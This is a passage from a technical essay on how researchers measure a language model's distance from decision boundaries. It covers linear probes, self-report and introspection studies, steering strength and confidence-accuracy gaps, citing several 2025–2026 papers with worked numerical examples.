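A flat boundary might be too simple for a property such as correctness. Cho and colleagues tested this by reducing the activations to the eight dimensions most closely related to correctness and comparing several ways of classifying answers there:

| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The side of a fitted plane | 0.773 |
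| Centroid distance | Distances to the average right and average wrong answer | 0.771 |
| Nearest neighbours | The labels of the ten closest answers | 0.748 |
| Local density | Whether right or wrong answers are more crowded nearby | 0.701 |

In a separate comparison of nine models, the linear and centroid methods differed by at most 0.02. Cho and colleagues conclude that right and wrong answers form two clouds of similar shape in different places, so two averages are enough to separate them. Splitting each class into two or three clusters made the results worse, which supports this conclusion. The poor result for local density is weaker support, since density is hard to estimate in eight dimensions from the few hundred questions in TruthfulQA.

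Although the two best methods have almost the same AUROC, they can disagree about which cases are borderline. Cho and colleagues' centroid measure is equivalent to the log-odds

‖h − μ_wrong‖ − ‖h − μ_right‖

The centroid score is zero on the plane halfway between the averages, but it doesn't rise steadily with distance from that plane. Suppose the average right answer is at (1, 0) and the average wrong one is at (−1, 0). The point (0.5, 0) is 0.5 from the plane and has a centroid score of 1. The point (1, 5) is twice as far from the plane but scores only 0.39, because it is far from both averages. The score can also never exceed the distance between the averages. If the two clouds have the same shape, the log-odds of being right depend only on which side of a plane a case is on and how far it is from that plane, so probe distance is the better measure.

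A probe's dividing plane may work for only one kind of question. Probes that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, which is worse than guessing, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The two probes' weights were almost perpendicular. Training on several question sets raised the average on the first three to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. An experimenter should therefore train the probe on cases like those the self-reports are about, because when the AUROC is below 0.5, a large positive distance suggests that an answer is wrong.

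The choice of layer matters too. In one model, the AUROC rose from 0.52 at the first layer to 0.92 at the best layer. Using five dimensions instead of one at the best layer raised it only from 0.86 to 0.92.

### Representations that stretch at a boundary

Equal distances in activation space need not correspond to equal differences between cases. People show a similar effect, called categorical perception. Two sounds on either side of the boundary between "b" and "p" seem more different to them than two sounds that are just as far apart but within one category. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) looked for this effect in six models reading numbers.

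Cacioli put each number from 4 to 20 into four sentences, such as one about the number of cases observed, and averaged its activations over them. The distances between numbers mostly followed the difference between their logarithms. But the fit improved, at every layer in the main analysis of all six models, when the formula also added a fixed distance between one-digit and two-digit numbers. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times as long as the average neighbouring step, compared with 0.92 to 1.07 times at 15, a control position. The effect was larger at 100.

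The stretch seems to come from how numbers are written more than from what they mean. Temperatures showed no stretch at about 22 °C, where English speakers might switch from "cold" to "hot". The effect doesn't require a change in the number of tokens, because Llama 3 showed it despite using one token each for 9 and 10. The temperature result covers only one pair of everyday categories, so it doesn't rule out stretching at a boundary such as refusal.

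Suppose a probe's line lies midway between 9 and 10, and ordinary steps between numbers are 1 unit long, but the step across the line is stretched to 2.29 units, as in Mistral 7B. Then 9 and 10 are each about 1.15 units from the line instead of 0.5. If a model misreported only the numbers on either side of each line, its margin for error would look more than twice as wide at 10 as at 15. The stretch doesn't change the order of the cases, so a test for whether errors cluster near the line still works, but the margin's width in activation units is misleading.

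A stretch could also reduce errors. If a report depends on a reading of this distance with noise of 1 unit, the stretch lowers the error rate for 9 and 10 from 31% to 13%, provided it lies along the direction the report uses. Cacioli measured distance over all the activations and found that their main direction of variation turns by 82 to 90 degrees at 10. A probe for the number of digits would probably register most of the extra distance, while a probe for numerical size might register little of it.

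A clear internal boundary doesn't guarantee that a model can report it. When Cacioli asked whether each number had one digit or two, Gemma's answers switched at exactly 10 and Qwen's at 11 or 12, but the other four models showed no usable switch. Some of those four may have been unable to handle the test format. Mistral's and Phi's answers were near 50% once Cacioli averaged over the order of the options, and Phi was also at chance when asked which of two numbers was larger. The base version of Llama 3 has no training in answering such questions.

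A model may not rely on the layer where the boundary is clearest. In Llama 3 8B, shifting activations along the digit-count direction changed the model's confidence in comparing two numbers by 0.62 logits at layer 5, but by only 0.02 at layer 16, where the categories were easier to distinguish.

### Reading the probe before or after the question

A probe can read a model's state before the model is asked about it, while the model processes the question, or as the model starts to answer. Martorell and Bianchi compared these three moments in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user.

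The researchers studied four contrasts: sad or happy (which they call wellbeing), bored or interested, distracted or focused, and planning or impulsive. To build each probe, they had the model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under a system prompt that asked for one extreme, then again under a prompt asking for the other. To check the probes, they told the models to reply in, for example, the happiest or saddest way possible, then removed the instruction and ran the probe on the reply. The median gap between the two extremes was 2.0 to 6.7 standard deviations, depending on the contrast.

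After each reply, the researchers asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for instance on how happy it was "right now". They then deleted the question so it could not influence later turns. They took the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, instead of sampling a single digit.

In the table below, the link is how many standard deviations the rating rises when the probe reading rises by one standard deviation. The table includes the link's range across the four contrasts. The third column covers only combinations of model and contrast with a significant positive link, and the fourth covers all 32 combinations.

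| Where they read the probe | Link with the rating | Variance in ratings explained, significant links | Variance explained, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole reply before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| The start of the answer to the question | 0.09 to 0.33 | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| The start of the next reply, with no rating question | −0.02 to 0.04 | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Among combinations with a significant link, the probe therefore explained about seven times as much of the rating after the question as before it. These combinations differ between the two positions (13 before the question and 19 after), and selecting them by significance inflates the percentages. The last column avoids this problem and shows the same contrast.

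Asking the question also changed the reading. The reading at the start of the answer differed from the one at the start of the next ordinary reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Martorell and Bianchi used the standard deviation of readings from ordinary replies. Readings after the question typically varied only a fifth as much, so the shift would be about five times as large if measured in standard deviations of those readings.

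The order of the cases also changed, so changing b cannot correct for the shift as it could if every case had shifted equally. Readings at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between the reading after the rating question and the one at the start of the next ordinary reply was only 0.12. Cases that look close to a boundary after the question may therefore have been far from it before the question.

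Martorell and Bianchi describe this as the question displacing the model's state. The shift could also be an effect of the answer format on the probe. A question about the length of the previous reply, which has nothing to do with feelings, moved the reading by the same median amount. Both questions asked for a single digit, and the researchers had trained the probes on ordinary sentences. In either case, the later reading can't replace the earlier one.

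The format alone doesn't explain why the rating follows the later reading. The link between the happiness rating and the wellbeing probe was 0.33 after the happiness question but only 0.07 after the question about length. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the model's state after the question may already contain the number it is about to give. If so, a probe distance measured at that point would agree with the self-report partly because both reflect that number.

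An experiment with Llama 3.2 3B suggests that the rating depends little on the model's state during the preceding reply. When the researchers added a probe's direction to the activations only during that reply, the probe's reading there moved by 9 to 16 standard deviations, but the rating hardly changed. Adding it from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the effect of adding it throughout. Asking how the model had felt *while writing its last response* strengthened the link between the rating and the earlier reading by at most 0.05.

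The ratings were also poor at separating one state from another. A rating was more closely linked to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. A model's rating of itself was linked almost as closely to its rating of the *user* (0.27 to 0.38) as to its rating of "the assistant" in the third person (0.31 to 0.44). The link between a model's rating and its state before the question was no stronger in larger models.

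Noise in the probes could account for part of the weak link before the question, but it would have to be extreme to account for all of it. If the true state explained half of the variation in ratings, a probe would explain only 2% if its reliability were as low as 0.04. A more serious possibility is that the probes measure the tone of a reply, not what the rating question is about. The check with instructed replies can't exclude this, because telling a model to sound happy also changes its tone.

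These results may not apply to every kind of self-report. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues traced Gemma 3's stated confidence to a stored assessment, and a report about a stored state could still reflect that state even if the question disturbs the activations at later tokens. Researchers still have to show this for each target by testing whether a reading taken before the question predicts the report. Martorell and Bianchi's probes have no constant b, and their ratings are on a scale without a boundary, so their study doesn't test for error clustering.

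### Predicting labels made from a model's own activations

A different kind of experiment starts with the boundary. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, asked models to report which side of a threshold their own activations were on. They used sentences from the ETHICS dataset, in which a narrator describes doing something acceptable or unacceptable. The labels came from these steps:

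1. Choose a direction, w, in the activations of one layer.
2. Average the activations over all the tokens of a sentence and calculate w·h.
3. Label the sentence 1 if the result is above the median for that direction, and 0 if it is below.

The researchers then showed the model up to several hundred labelled sentences in one conversation and asked it to label a new one. The prompt described the label as a score of the activation of the model's "brain". Some directions came from a logistic probe that separated acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them.

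Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on the first principal components than on later ones. A classifier with full access to the activations was much more accurate than the model on every direction, so Li and colleagues conclude that models can report only a small part of what their activations contain.

The task is almost ideal for measuring whether errors cluster near the threshold. The threshold defines the label, so the experimenter knows each sentence's exact distance from it. The model's self-report also has a signed distance, because Li and colleagues took it from the logit difference between "1" and "0". But they break down accuracy by direction, layer and number of examples, not by distance from the threshold.

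The missing analysis could show whether errors cluster near the threshold or are equally common at every distance from it. If the values of w·h follow a normal distribution, a model that reads them with noise as large as their standard deviation gets 75% of the labels right, and so does a model that guesses on a random half of the sentences and is right on the rest. Because the threshold is the median, 38% of the sentences would lie within half a standard deviation of it, so there would be many close cases to examine.

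Some clustering would occur even if the model had perfect access to its activations, because it must infer the threshold from the examples. With eight random examples, the nearest one on each side of the threshold is typically about a third of a standard deviation away, and the labels don't show where the threshold lies between those two. With 256 examples, that distance falls to about a hundredth of a standard deviation. A test for clustering should therefore use prompts with many examples.

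### Could the sentence alone give the answer away?

A model might also predict the labels without using its activations as evidence about itself. If sentences about kindness are usually labeled 1 and sentences about cruelty are usually labeled 0, the model can sort new sentences by their content. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ran two controls for this in *Can LLMs Introspect?*.

In the first, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. This produces an arbitrary direction, so the labels still depend exactly on the model's activations but no longer match an obvious topic. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 70B and a Qwen model.

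In the second control, Singh and colleagues trained probes on the input alone. They averaged the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, when the model has not yet combined any words, and used the averages to predict the labels based on the principal components. With the same number of examples, these probes matched or outperformed the models, so success at the task doesn't require access to later activations.

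This is convincing evidence that Li and colleagues' results don't establish privileged access, but it doesn't show that the models lack it. An arbitrary direction is hard to find, even for a classifier that sees every activation. If activations varied equally along 4,096 directions, a difference-of-means probe trained on 256 examples would reach an accuracy of only about 56%. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, which makes the task easier, but a fair test would still compare the model with a classifier that sees the activations and learns from the same examples. Input-only probes have a different limitation. A model computes all its activations from its input, so the input is in principle always enough to predict them, and what matters is how much computation the prediction takes.

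The controls also matter for interpreting error clustering, because errors can cluster near the internal threshold even when the model has no access to its own activations. A sentence such as "I told my sister her painting was nice" might be morally ambiguous and also lie close to the threshold. A model that judged only content would often mislabel such a sentence but make few mistakes on sentences about theft or charity. One could separate this explanation from access to activations by choosing sentences that get the same score from the input-only probe but lie at different distances from the threshold. If the error rate still falls with distance among those sentences, the model is using something that the simple probe misses.

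A similar dispute concerns a model's conflicting beliefs. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the task to ask models which belief dominates in their activations when a prompt contradicts something they have learned, for example by saying that Rome is the capital of France. The models predicted the right category 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues' input-only probes, which saw just two names such as "Paris" and "Rome", were right 48% to 57% of the time. The probes had an advantage because they could learn from up to 450 examples while the models saw 30, but the result does show that the names alone carry much of the information.

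In a further test, the belief study left the text unchanged and inserted activations that represent the contradicting belief, which changed the model's reports in the expected direction. Singh and colleagues reply that the inserted activations could alter an ordinary judgement about the two names, as they would any other output that depends on those names. They argue that a report counts as introspection only if it represents the model's state *as* a state of the model, which a correct answer can't establish. Classifying a review's sentiment also depends on hidden activations, and nobody calls it introspection. Related doubts apply to Li and colleagues' companion experiments, in which models try to *control* their activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) and *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) both consider simpler explanations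 for success, such as learning from the visible scores.

Singh and colleagues also examined reports about tampering. In earlier work, researchers had added a vector for some concept to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected "thought". Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unaltered. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which could often detect real injections, frequently reported an injection here too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two cases apart. The reports may therefore follow a boundary between usual and unusual states, whereas the question is about the boundary between altered and unaltered activations. If so, the length of the added vector is the wrong distance for judging these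 reports, because a strange enough prompt can put an unaltered model far past the boundary its reports follow.

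## Checking a measure against known distances, interventions and other measures

Each of the four measures can put a case at the wrong distance from a boundary, or on the wrong side of it, and researchers can't detect the mistake from the number alone. They can check for such mistakes by applying the measure to a task whose boundary they set themselves, intervening on the model until its behaviour changes, or comparing the measure with a different one.

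### Choices with known weights

In the perceptual tasks, the experimenters knew how strong the evidence was because they had made the images. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, similarly created preferences whose strength they knew. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos. The options differ in five attributes, which for condos include ceiling height and floor area. Each character has a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute and picks the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

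Because the rule is a weighted sum, every choice has a signed distance from the boundary between options A and B:

x = Σ w_i · (a_i − b_i) / range_i

Here w_i is the weight of attribute i, a_i and b_i are its values for the two options, and range_i is the gap between its highest and lowest possible values. Suppose the weights are 80, −60, 40, −20 and 10, and the scaled differences are 0.5, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The distance is then 40 − 24 − 4 − 4 + 3 = 11. The character picks A narrowly, because the largest possible distance with these weights is 210.

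A fine-tuned model doesn't follow the intended weights exactly, so its boundary differs slightly from the intended one. To find the weights each model had learned, the researchers gave it 50 new choices per character and fitted a logistic regression to its answers. The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. Distances should therefore be calculated from the learned weights.

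In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to rate how heavily they weighed each attribute, from −100 to 100. The average of ten reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to give the correct weights for half of the characters. This raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlation for 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The highest correlation they cite for people is about 0.80.

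### From a correlation to an error profile

Plunkett and colleagues don't report accuracy by distance, but it could be calculated from their data. A reported weight above zero for ceiling height amounts to "I prefer higher ceilings", which is true if the learned weight is also above zero. The boundary is therefore a weight of zero, and the learned weight is the signed distance from it. One could sort the 500 attributes by learned weight and count how often the reported weight has the opposite sign.

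The published correlation can't settle what this count would show. Here are two imaginary reporters whose reports both correlate with the true weights at 0.54, with weights spread evenly from −100 to 100:

| Reporter | Wrong sign at a weight of 10 | Wrong sign at a weight of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every weight with the same amount of noise | 46% | 16% |
| Reports 54% of weights exactly and the rest at random | 23% | 23% |

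The first reporter's errors cluster at the boundary, while the second's are equally likely at any distance from it. The learned weights also contain errors, because they come from only 50 choices per character. A real analysis would have to allow for this by using half of the choices for the sign and the other half for the distance.

It may seem more natural to test the choices themselves, by using the reported weights to predict each choice and checking whether the wrong predictions are close to the boundary. But they almost certainly would be. Reported weights that are partly right define a tilted version of the true boundary, and a small tilt changes the prediction only for cases close to it. If the scaled differences vary independently and follow a normal distribution, and a character's reported weights correlate with the learned ones at ρ, the error rate is approximately

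Φ(−ρ|x| / √(1 − ρ²))

with x in standard deviations. For ρ = 0.54, that is 50% at the boundary, 26% at a distance of 1 and 10% at 2. For ρ = 0.74, it is 50%, 14% and 1.4%. This clustering follows from the geometry, however the model arrives at its reports, so the analysis can measure the width of the error zone but can't test whether one exists.

A better test would be to ask the model for a new report about each choice, such as which attribute mattered most. In the condo example, the largest contribution is 40 and the next largest is 24, so the distance from the boundary for that report is 16. The model can't work out which attribute mattered most just by making the choice again.

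### When accurate reports appear

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family. They froze each model and trained a small set of additional parameters on the characters' choices, but not on reports. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accurate choices appeared long before accurate reports. At checkpoint 1000, its learned weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its learned weights at only about 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

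The delay appears only in some models and settings. When the Qwen model could reason before answering, its reports didn't show the same early dip in accuracy. In Gemma 4, the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed inaccurate. In the Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports ended up negatively correlated with the learned weights. If that pattern holds across the range of weights, sign errors would become more common further from zero instead of clustering near it.

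Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference has to be stored in an early enough layer for the model's existing machinery to put it into words. In a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers led to much more accurate reports than training all of them. Training only later layers did not help, so the benefit didn't come just from training fewer weights.

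This study doesn't break down accuracy by distance either, but it is useful for checking a distance measure because its two checkpoints make fairly similar choices and give very different reports. A sound measure of distance from the choice boundary should therefore change little between them. If a measure changes as much as the reports do, it is probably measuring something about the reports.

Atkinson and colleagues also recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B" on every trial, which give a logit difference that can be compared with the weighted difference x. The two should cross zero at the same point and increase together. But the comparison needs trials that weren't used to fit the weights in x. The researchers fitted each character's weights to the probabilities from 16 choices, so comparing x with those same probabilities would overstate the agreement.

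### The smallest step that changes the behaviour

Most targets, including refusal and knowledge, have no weights that an experimenter can set, but an experimenter can still steer the model and find the smallest step that changes its behaviour. If a probe puts a case at a distance of −3 from its plane, a step of 3 along the probe's direction will by definition bring the case to the plane, where the probe's classification changes. The model's behaviour will change at the same point only if the probe's plane is also the model's own boundary.

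Suppose that the model's boundary is a plane too, but tilted by an angle θ from the probe's. A case at a distance D from the model's boundary then needs a step of

D / cos θ

along the probe's direction. With no tilt, the step equals D. At 60 degrees it is twice as long, and at 90 degrees no step will work, because the case moves parallel to the model's boundary.

Suppose a model has two activations and its behaviour changes where the first is zero. A probe has direction (0.6, 0.8), and its plane passes through the origin. The points (−3, 4) and (−3, −1) are both 3 units from the model's boundary, and both need a step of 5 along the probe's direction to reach it, so the step length correctly ranks them as equally close. Their probe distances are +1.4 and −2.6, which puts the first point on the wrong side, and the second appears nearly twice as far away.

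Comparing the two numbers over many cases can therefore show what is wrong with a probe. If every step differs from the probe distance by the same amount, the plane has the right direction but the wrong position. If the differences vary from case to case, the plane is probably tilted. If no reasonable step changes the behaviour, the model may not use that direction at all.

Training the probe on the model's own yes-or-no answers instead of the correct answers can bring the two planes closer together. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) does this for 16 models and steers along each probe. The paper also checks that d′, which measures how well the model tells cases apart, stays stable, because a step that lowers it does more than move cases towards a threshold. For one Qwen model, no steering strength kept d′ stable.

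Many researchers instead steer along the difference between two class averages. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) proves that this direction is the shortest route to the boundary if the activations form an elliptical cloud and the boundary is perpendicular to one of the cloud's axes. If the second condition fails, the steps are too long. For example, suppose two activations vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the boundary is perpendicular to (1, 1). The difference between the averages then points along (1, 9), 39 degrees away from the shortest route, so every step is 28% too long.

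### How steering can give the wrong distance

Steering more strongly doesn't always move a model further towards the intended answer. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove for a simplified model that, as steering strength increases, most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall. They observe the same pattern in real language models. The strength at which the peak occurs depends on the prompt.

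Suppose "No" has a logit of 2, "Yes" has a logit equal to the steering strength α, and "Absolutely" has a logit of 2α − 6. The model says "No" until α reaches 2, "Yes" from 2 to 6, and "Absolutely" after that. An experimenter who tries only a strength of 8 will never see the "Yes". A safer method is to start from zero and increase the strength in small steps until the answer first changes. Bodin and colleagues try every whole-number strength within a range and record the lowest one that changes the answer, so a value of 5 means the change came between 4 and 5. They also record cases where the text degenerates. If the text degenerates before the answer changes, the distance is unknown, and treating it as very large would be a mistake.

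Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that at very high strengths, the added vector overwhelms everything else and the output no longer depends on the prompt. The model then gives the same answer for cases near the boundary and far from it, so a change in its answer at that strength doesn't indicate how far a case is from the boundary.

In their simplified model, a unit of steering changes the logit difference by the same amount for every prompt. The smallest step that reaches the choice boundary is the logit difference divided by that amount, so logit difference and step size rank cases identically. Real models are less regular. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) discusses evidence that a vector can work on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, in individual cases. Suppose three cases each have a logit difference of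 −2, which makes them equally close to the boundary by that measure. If a unit of steering adds 1 to the first, 0.25 to the second and −0.5 to the third, the first needs a step of 2 to reach the boundary, the second needs a step of 8, and the third needs a step of 4 in the opposite direction. Trying small steps in both directions reveals such differences.

The separation between two classes of activations can help predict which directions are more trustworthy. Braun tested 36 sets of two-option questions on Llama 2 7B and found that steering was more reliable when the two classes were well separated along the steering direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended this to six models and 38 datasets in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They divided the squared distance between the class averages by the total variance within the classes. This ratio correlated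 at 0.76 with how strongly a unit of steering moved the logit difference.

In artificial data where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew the true direction, the ratio also had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one. A low ratio is therefore a reason to distrust step lengths. They caution that their evidence is correlational, and a high ratio doesn't guarantee that every case responds equally.

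Activations may also lie on a curved surface, so that a straight step leaves the region where the model normally operates. On a circle with a radius of 1, two opposite points are 2 units apart in a straight line and 3.14 units apart along the circle, and the straight path goes through the centre, where there are no points. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) calculated the ratio of curved to straight distance for 500 random pairs of activations for each of four concepts, including power-seeking. Many of the ratios were well above 1, and they differed between concepts.

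Those ratios may overstate the curvature. Raval and colleagues used neural networks to compress the activations, and their formula divides a path length measured in activation units by a straight-line distance in the compressed space. If the compression halved every distance, the ratio would be 2 even in a flat space. The stronger evidence for curvature is that steering along a curve worked better than steering in a straight line in the two small models they tested. An experimenter who takes a long straight step risks changing the behaviour by making the activation abnormal rather than by moving it across the boundary.

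The abstention experiments showed that steering can also move the boundary. The smallest effective step is therefore most informative when it is short, because a short step changes little else in the model's processing. Like counting, the method works best for contested cases.

### What each measure is a measure of

Comparing measures is cheaper than steering, but the four measures don't all claim to measure the same thing:

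| Measure | Boundary | Sign | Access needed | Cost per case | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling consistency | Where the model's usual behaviour changes | Yes, as log-odds | Text only | Ten or more runs | Saturates far from the boundary |
| Logit difference | Where the preferred answer token changes | Yes | Logits | One run | Misses variation in the reasoning or wording before that token |
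| Semantic entropy | None; shows how spread out free-form answers are | No | Text and a judge of meaning | About ten runs, plus comparisons | Can be high even when one answer clearly leads |
| Probe distance | Where the training labels change | Yes | Activations | One run, after training on labelled cases | The plane may be misplaced, or the model may not use it |

Even two good measures of the same distance won't agree perfectly, because both contain noise. If their errors are independent, the correlation to expect is

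√(R₁ · R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.57, the expected correlation is 0.69, so an observed value of 0.65 would be no cause for concern. A value of 0.2 would suggest that the measures are about different things. Researchers can estimate each reliability by taking the measurement twice, for example with two separate batches of runs.

Close agreement between two measures is evidence for them only if they could have disagreed. For a single-token answer at temperature 1, answer counts and logits reflect the same probabilities, so a bias toward the letter A will distort both in the same direction.

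Disagreements between measures can be informative too:

| Disagreement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Samples are split, but the logit difference is large in every run | The model settles on an answer during its reasoning, before the answer token |
| Semantic entropy is high, but one answer has most of the samples | The leader has many weak rivals, so the choice isn't close |
| Samples are split, but the probe reading is far from zero | The choice happens after the point where the probe reads, or the probe is about another boundary |
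| Samples agree on a wrong answer, and stated confidence is high | The case is far from the choice boundary but on the wrong side of the correctness boundary |

### Confidence and accuracy in different directions

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared several measures on the same questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B to estimate how often each model answered correctly. They then trained one probe to predict this accuracy from activations at the end of the question, and another to predict the confidence the model stated when it had to rate itself without solving the problem. On new questions, Qwen's accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy, and its confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

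The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. This alone is weak evidence that the signals are separate, because nearly any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give similar readings if the activations they use rise and fall together.

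Miao and Ungar ran further tests that address much of this problem. They extracted ten directions for confidence and ten for accuracy, then looked for the combinations from each set that correlated best with each other. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.40. The accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power when they removed all ten confidence directions from the activations, and the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% when they removed the accuracy directions. A distance based on stated confidence would therefore rank the questions quite differently from one based on the accuracy probe, even if neither contained much noise.

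The relationship between confidence and accuracy also depended on the prompt. For this comparison, the researchers computed a direction for confidence by taking the difference between average activations for high and low confidence, and did the same for accuracy. The similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response. A direction that tracks both signals under one prompt may therefore track them in opposite ways under another.

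On competition mathematics problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 68 to 75 percentage points for the probability of the answer token and 15 to 36 points for stated confidence. The gap for stated confidence fell to between 3 and 11 points when the researchers used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each stated confidence up or down. This gap measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, not how well confidence ranks cases. The gap for token probability may have been so large because the models had written out their working first.

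Miao and Ungar don't compare how error rates vary with distance under the four measures. One could do this by plotting error rate against distance for a single set of self-reports, once with each measure. The measure with the steepest curve wouldn't necessarily be the best, because a measure that partly reflects the self-reports can exaggerate how much errors cluster near the boundary.

### Errors that probes detect and confidence misses

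Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems. In some conversations, they replaced the model's earlier answer with a wrong one, such as a number off by one or ten times too large. Probes distinguished these conversations from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The best measure based on token probabilities reached only 0.69, and the average gap between the top two tokens did no better. When asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave the highest or lowest possible score, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both.

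Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing without saying, but the models rated their answers, while the probes detected a mistake in the conversation. A model can overcome an earlier mistake, or fail for an unrelated reason. The probes had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.53 for predicting whether the inserted error would make the final answer wrong. Their readings would suit the report "this conversation contains a mistake", but they would be a poor measure of distance for "my answer is right", which is what a confidence score expresses.

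The chance-level result is less certain than the detection result. The published percentages for Qwen3 4B imply that each condition had 86 problems and that the model solved 25 of them when the conversation was unaltered. Only those 25 could count as spoiled, so the standard error of the AUROC is at least 0.07, and the test could easily miss a modest ability to predict failure.

Some of the detection may also come from the inserted numbers themselves. In Qwen 2.5 3B, a probe on the average of the input tokens had an AUROC of about 0.91 before any layer had combined information from different tokens. But probes whose training data contained no off-by-one errors still detected such errors with scores of 0.92 to 0.99, which unusually large numbers can't explain.

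### Unanimous samples and a probe reading near zero

Suppose that a model declines to answer the Rosenblatt Award question in all 20 runs, but a probe for declining puts the question only 0.1 standard deviations from its plane. Sampling suggests a settled case and the probe a borderline one. There are several ways to explain this:

- **The samples prove less than they seem to.** A model that declines 86% of the time will decline in all 20 runs about 5% of the time. The true distance could be as small as 1.8 in log-odds.
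- **The temperature is too low.** Near temperature zero, even a near tie produces 20 identical responses.
- **The plane is in the wrong place.** The model will then also decline most other questions with readings near zero, and changing the probe's constant b will correct the distances.
- **The probe reads something else.** Questions with readings near zero will then include both firm refusals to answer and firm answers, and moving the plane won't separate them.

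More runs at temperature 1 would test the first two explanations, and checking other questions with similar readings would help test the last two. Steering is a more direct test. If a very small step towards answering makes the model answer, the question is close to the abstention boundary and the unanimous samples were misleading. If moderate steps don't change the model's response to this question but do change its responses to others, the question is probably far from the boundary, and the probe's reading is wrong here.

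If the probe predicted whether the model would answer correctly rather than whether it would decline, there would be no conflict. A model with a strict abstention threshold may always decline a question that it would have an even chance of getting right.
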